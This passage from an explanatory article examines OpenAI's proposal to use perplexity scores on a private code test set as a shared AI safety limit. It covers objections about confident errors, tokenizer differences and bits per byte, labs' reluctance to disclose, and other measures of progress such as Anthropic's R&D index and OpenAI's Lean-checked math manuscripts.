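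PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers raised a different objection, that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. Suppose one model gives every correct token a probability of 0.45 and some wrong token 0.55. Its first choice is always wrong, yet its log-perplexity is 0.80. A second model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 in seven cases out of ten and 0.01 in the other three. It is right 70 per cent of the time, but its log-perplexity is higher, at 1.39, because confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Real models seldom differ so neatly, so the example shows only that this can happen, not how often.

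O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, welcomed the data but argued that how well a model predicts text does not closely track its autonomy or potential for misuse. He would instead test whether a model completes tasks, stays within its permissions and behaves safely in an isolated environment. These tests are closer to what people fear, but a developer can run most of them only on a model that already exists. A developer can measure perplexity during pretraining and forecast the final score, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, so it could see that a run was likely to pass the limit before spending most of the money on it. An agreement could use both kinds of test at different stages.

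### Gains the score leaves out

Perplexity measures only pretraining. Pachocki acknowledged that a chain of thought greatly improves what a model can do but does not lower its perplexity score. If thezvi read the chart correctly, almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. If the industry had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly below GPT-4's score, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5, which many people found disappointing, but might have allowed every OpenAI reasoning model up to GPT-5.2.

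A limit on perplexity alone would also encourage developers to spend more on the kinds of training it does not cover. The effect of Pachocki's proposal therefore depends heavily on its "other measurements", which he did not specify.

The score also has an unknown floor. Some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable even in principle, such as the name a programmer picks for a variable, so no model can reach 0. The floor is the constant c in the formula from OpenAI's GPT-4 report. Suppose it were 0.60 for OpenAI's test. GPT-4, at 0.91, would have had 0.31 of avoidable error, and an improvement of 0.03 would have removed about a tenth of it. A model at 0.70 would have only 0.10 left, and the same improvement would remove nearly a third. Evenly spaced limits would then allow increasingly large jumps in ability. Pachocki expected smaller gains to matter more as models approached the floor,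 but OpenAI does not know what the floor is.

### Comparing one lab with another

Log-perplexity is an average per token, and developers use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary can cover a text with fewer, longer tokens, each of which is usually harder to predict. Lambert warns that a developer can lower its perplexity just by changing the size of the vocabulary. That would be an easy way to stay within a limit until someone checked the tokenizer.

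This may affect OpenAI's own chart. Thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer used 5 per cent fewer tokens for the same code, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. The flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 could then hide some progress.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested that labs might have to report bits per byte instead. A byte is a unit of computer storage, roughly one character of English text or code. The number of bytes in a file stays the same however a tokenizer divides it:

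bits per byte = (log-perplexity × tokens) ÷ (bytes × ln 2)

In this invented example, two labs test their models on the same file of 1,000,000 bytes. Multiplying a model's log-perplexity by the number of tokens gives its total error on the file, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts that total from natural logarithms to bits.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the file | 250,000 | 320,000 |
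| Log-perplexity | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Total error (log-perplexity × tokens) | 200,000 | 224,000 |
| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.323 |

Lab A's model predicts the file better. Lab B has the better log-perplexity only because its tokenizer cuts the file into more pieces, many of them easy to guess.

Bits per byte would not correct for differences in the models' training data. A model trained mostly on code will predict a file of code better than an equally capable model trained mostly on books. Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of his account of the code scores because their training made code a poor test of their general ability. OpenAI's models may also have an advantage on this test if the company trained them on other parts of its code.

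The test set is private and, as OpenAI admits, small. Scores on a small sample depend more on chance, though this matters less when every model is tested on the same sample. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artifact of the measurement. Thezvi doubted this but thought it possible, and outsiders cannot settle the question without the test. But if OpenAI published it, developers could train on it. A neutral organisation could instead hold several secret collections of text and test every lab's models on them, much as IBBIS controls the data from the DNA-screening paper. The labs would have to give it access to unreleased models.

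### Microsoft's score and the calls for Anthropic to follow

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the post "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile". In September, OpenAI and five other companies had signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common*, Altman thought discussing perplexity could help the companies meet their promise under the accord to set safety standards.

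Microsoft soon tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's private test set, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, or a perplexity of about 2.3. Suleyman said this was close to the score of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' scores are directly comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer. Microsoft's test shows that a comparison between companies is technically possible, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI's fiercest rivals will agree to one, because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and Suleyman called its access to the test set a special case.

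Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped that other companies would follow. By 30 November Anthropic had not published scores of this kind, and thezvi called on both Anthropic and Google to do so. He thought the first scores did not need to be comparable across labs, because it is most useful to know how fast each lab's own scores are falling. Anthropic had said it preferred tests of what models can do, but he complained that it had not named a specific alternative.

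Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, strongly suspected that the full version of METR's redacted review already contained Anthropic's perplexity scores, though he had no inside information. He argued that OpenAI's decision to release its own scores showed that such figures could not be very commercially sensitive. That is some evidence, but they can be more sensitive for one company than for another. For example, if Anthropic had found an unusually efficient way to train its models, a sudden fall in its scores might prompt rivals to look for it.

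Anthropic may also have had a legal reason to wait. It had recently gone public, and thezvi wrote that until 14 December it was in a "quiet period", when a company limits its public statements. He also pointed to Section 11 of the US Securities Act, which lets investors sue if the document a company files before selling shares is misleading or omits something important. If Anthropic published its scores soon after going public, investors could ask why it had left them out of that document, and a lawyer could challenge every choice behind the numbers.

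This is a blogger's reading of the law, and he said he did not know how serious the risk was. The end of the quiet period would remove only the first obstacle, since investors could still sue under Section 11 after 14 December. Microsoft is a listed company too, but it had not just sold shares for the first time. Anthropic also stated in the filing that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". A company can have good legal reasons to include such a sentence, but the disclaimer makes the public call a less useful guide to what Anthropic will do.

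### Two other kinds of evidence about unreleased models

Anthropic had released a different measure of progress in September. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This measure is more directly relevant than perplexity to the fear that AI will speed up its own development. But it depends on what counts as leading a piece of work, so another lab with the same working habits could report 10 per cent or 40. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings.

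The index measures both how good Claude is and how Anthropic works, so it would rise if managers gave the same model more responsibility. Perplexity does not have this problem, because a model's score on a fixed text doesn't depend on the job it is given.

In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Mathematicians could judge whether such a proof was valid without seeing the model, knowing its score or trusting OpenAI, though they still had to check that the formal statement matched the claim in the manuscript. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

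However, readers can learn little about a model's failures from a collection of its successes. The manuscripts would look the same whether the model tried 1,000 problems or 100,000 to produce them, but it would be far more reliable in the first case. They are also weak evidence of abilities outside mathematics. Still, they are the best of the three disclosures for showing that an unreleased model can do something remarkable, and they reveal less about how fast OpenAI is progressing than a series of scores does. Pachocki's chart would be easier to interpret if OpenAI gave each model a fixed set of new problems and published the failures too.

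### Coordination and the help to competitors

OpenAI's competitors learned how its models rank on one test and that it had a model with a better score than GPT-6.2. The chart gives no compute figures, so rivals cannot use it to work out how efficiently OpenAI trains its models, and the post does not describe the training data or the new methods. OpenAI therefore withheld most of what would help a rival copy its work but released the figure needed for a limit on perplexity.

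The chart could still speed up the race between AI companies. A company that had cut back on pretraining after GPT-4.5 now has good evidence that larger investments can pay off. News of success can be an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, but much of this news was already public because rivals could use OpenAI's released models and see them improving. The news about the unreleased model was more useful to them because it gave them time to respond before the model went on sale.

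Whether publishing the scores was worth the help it gave competitors depends on what other companies do. Developers can't keep to a common limit without a common measure, and one of them had to publish first. Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking for himself, was not sure that perplexity was the right measure for pacing, but he thought it much better than compute alone, because a large part of recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. Unlike a limit on perplexity, a limit on compute would become looser every time someone found a better training method.

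Regular publication could also help labs see what their rivals withhold. If every developer normally published a score with each new model, people would notice when one was missing. They would not notice a missing score for an unannounced model, though, and a false score would be hard to detect. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit could check for unannounced models and false scores, if the companies let them see the training runs.

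The potential benefit of OpenAI's chart to coordination seems larger than the commercial damage, mainly because OpenAI published so little about its methods. But OpenAI has not yet stopped any training because of the proposal, and a company can easily support a limit while nobody has said where it is. Publishing a score before a model is finished would be a stronger test, because a developer crosses a limit during training, perhaps months before release, when the information is also most valuable to its competitors.
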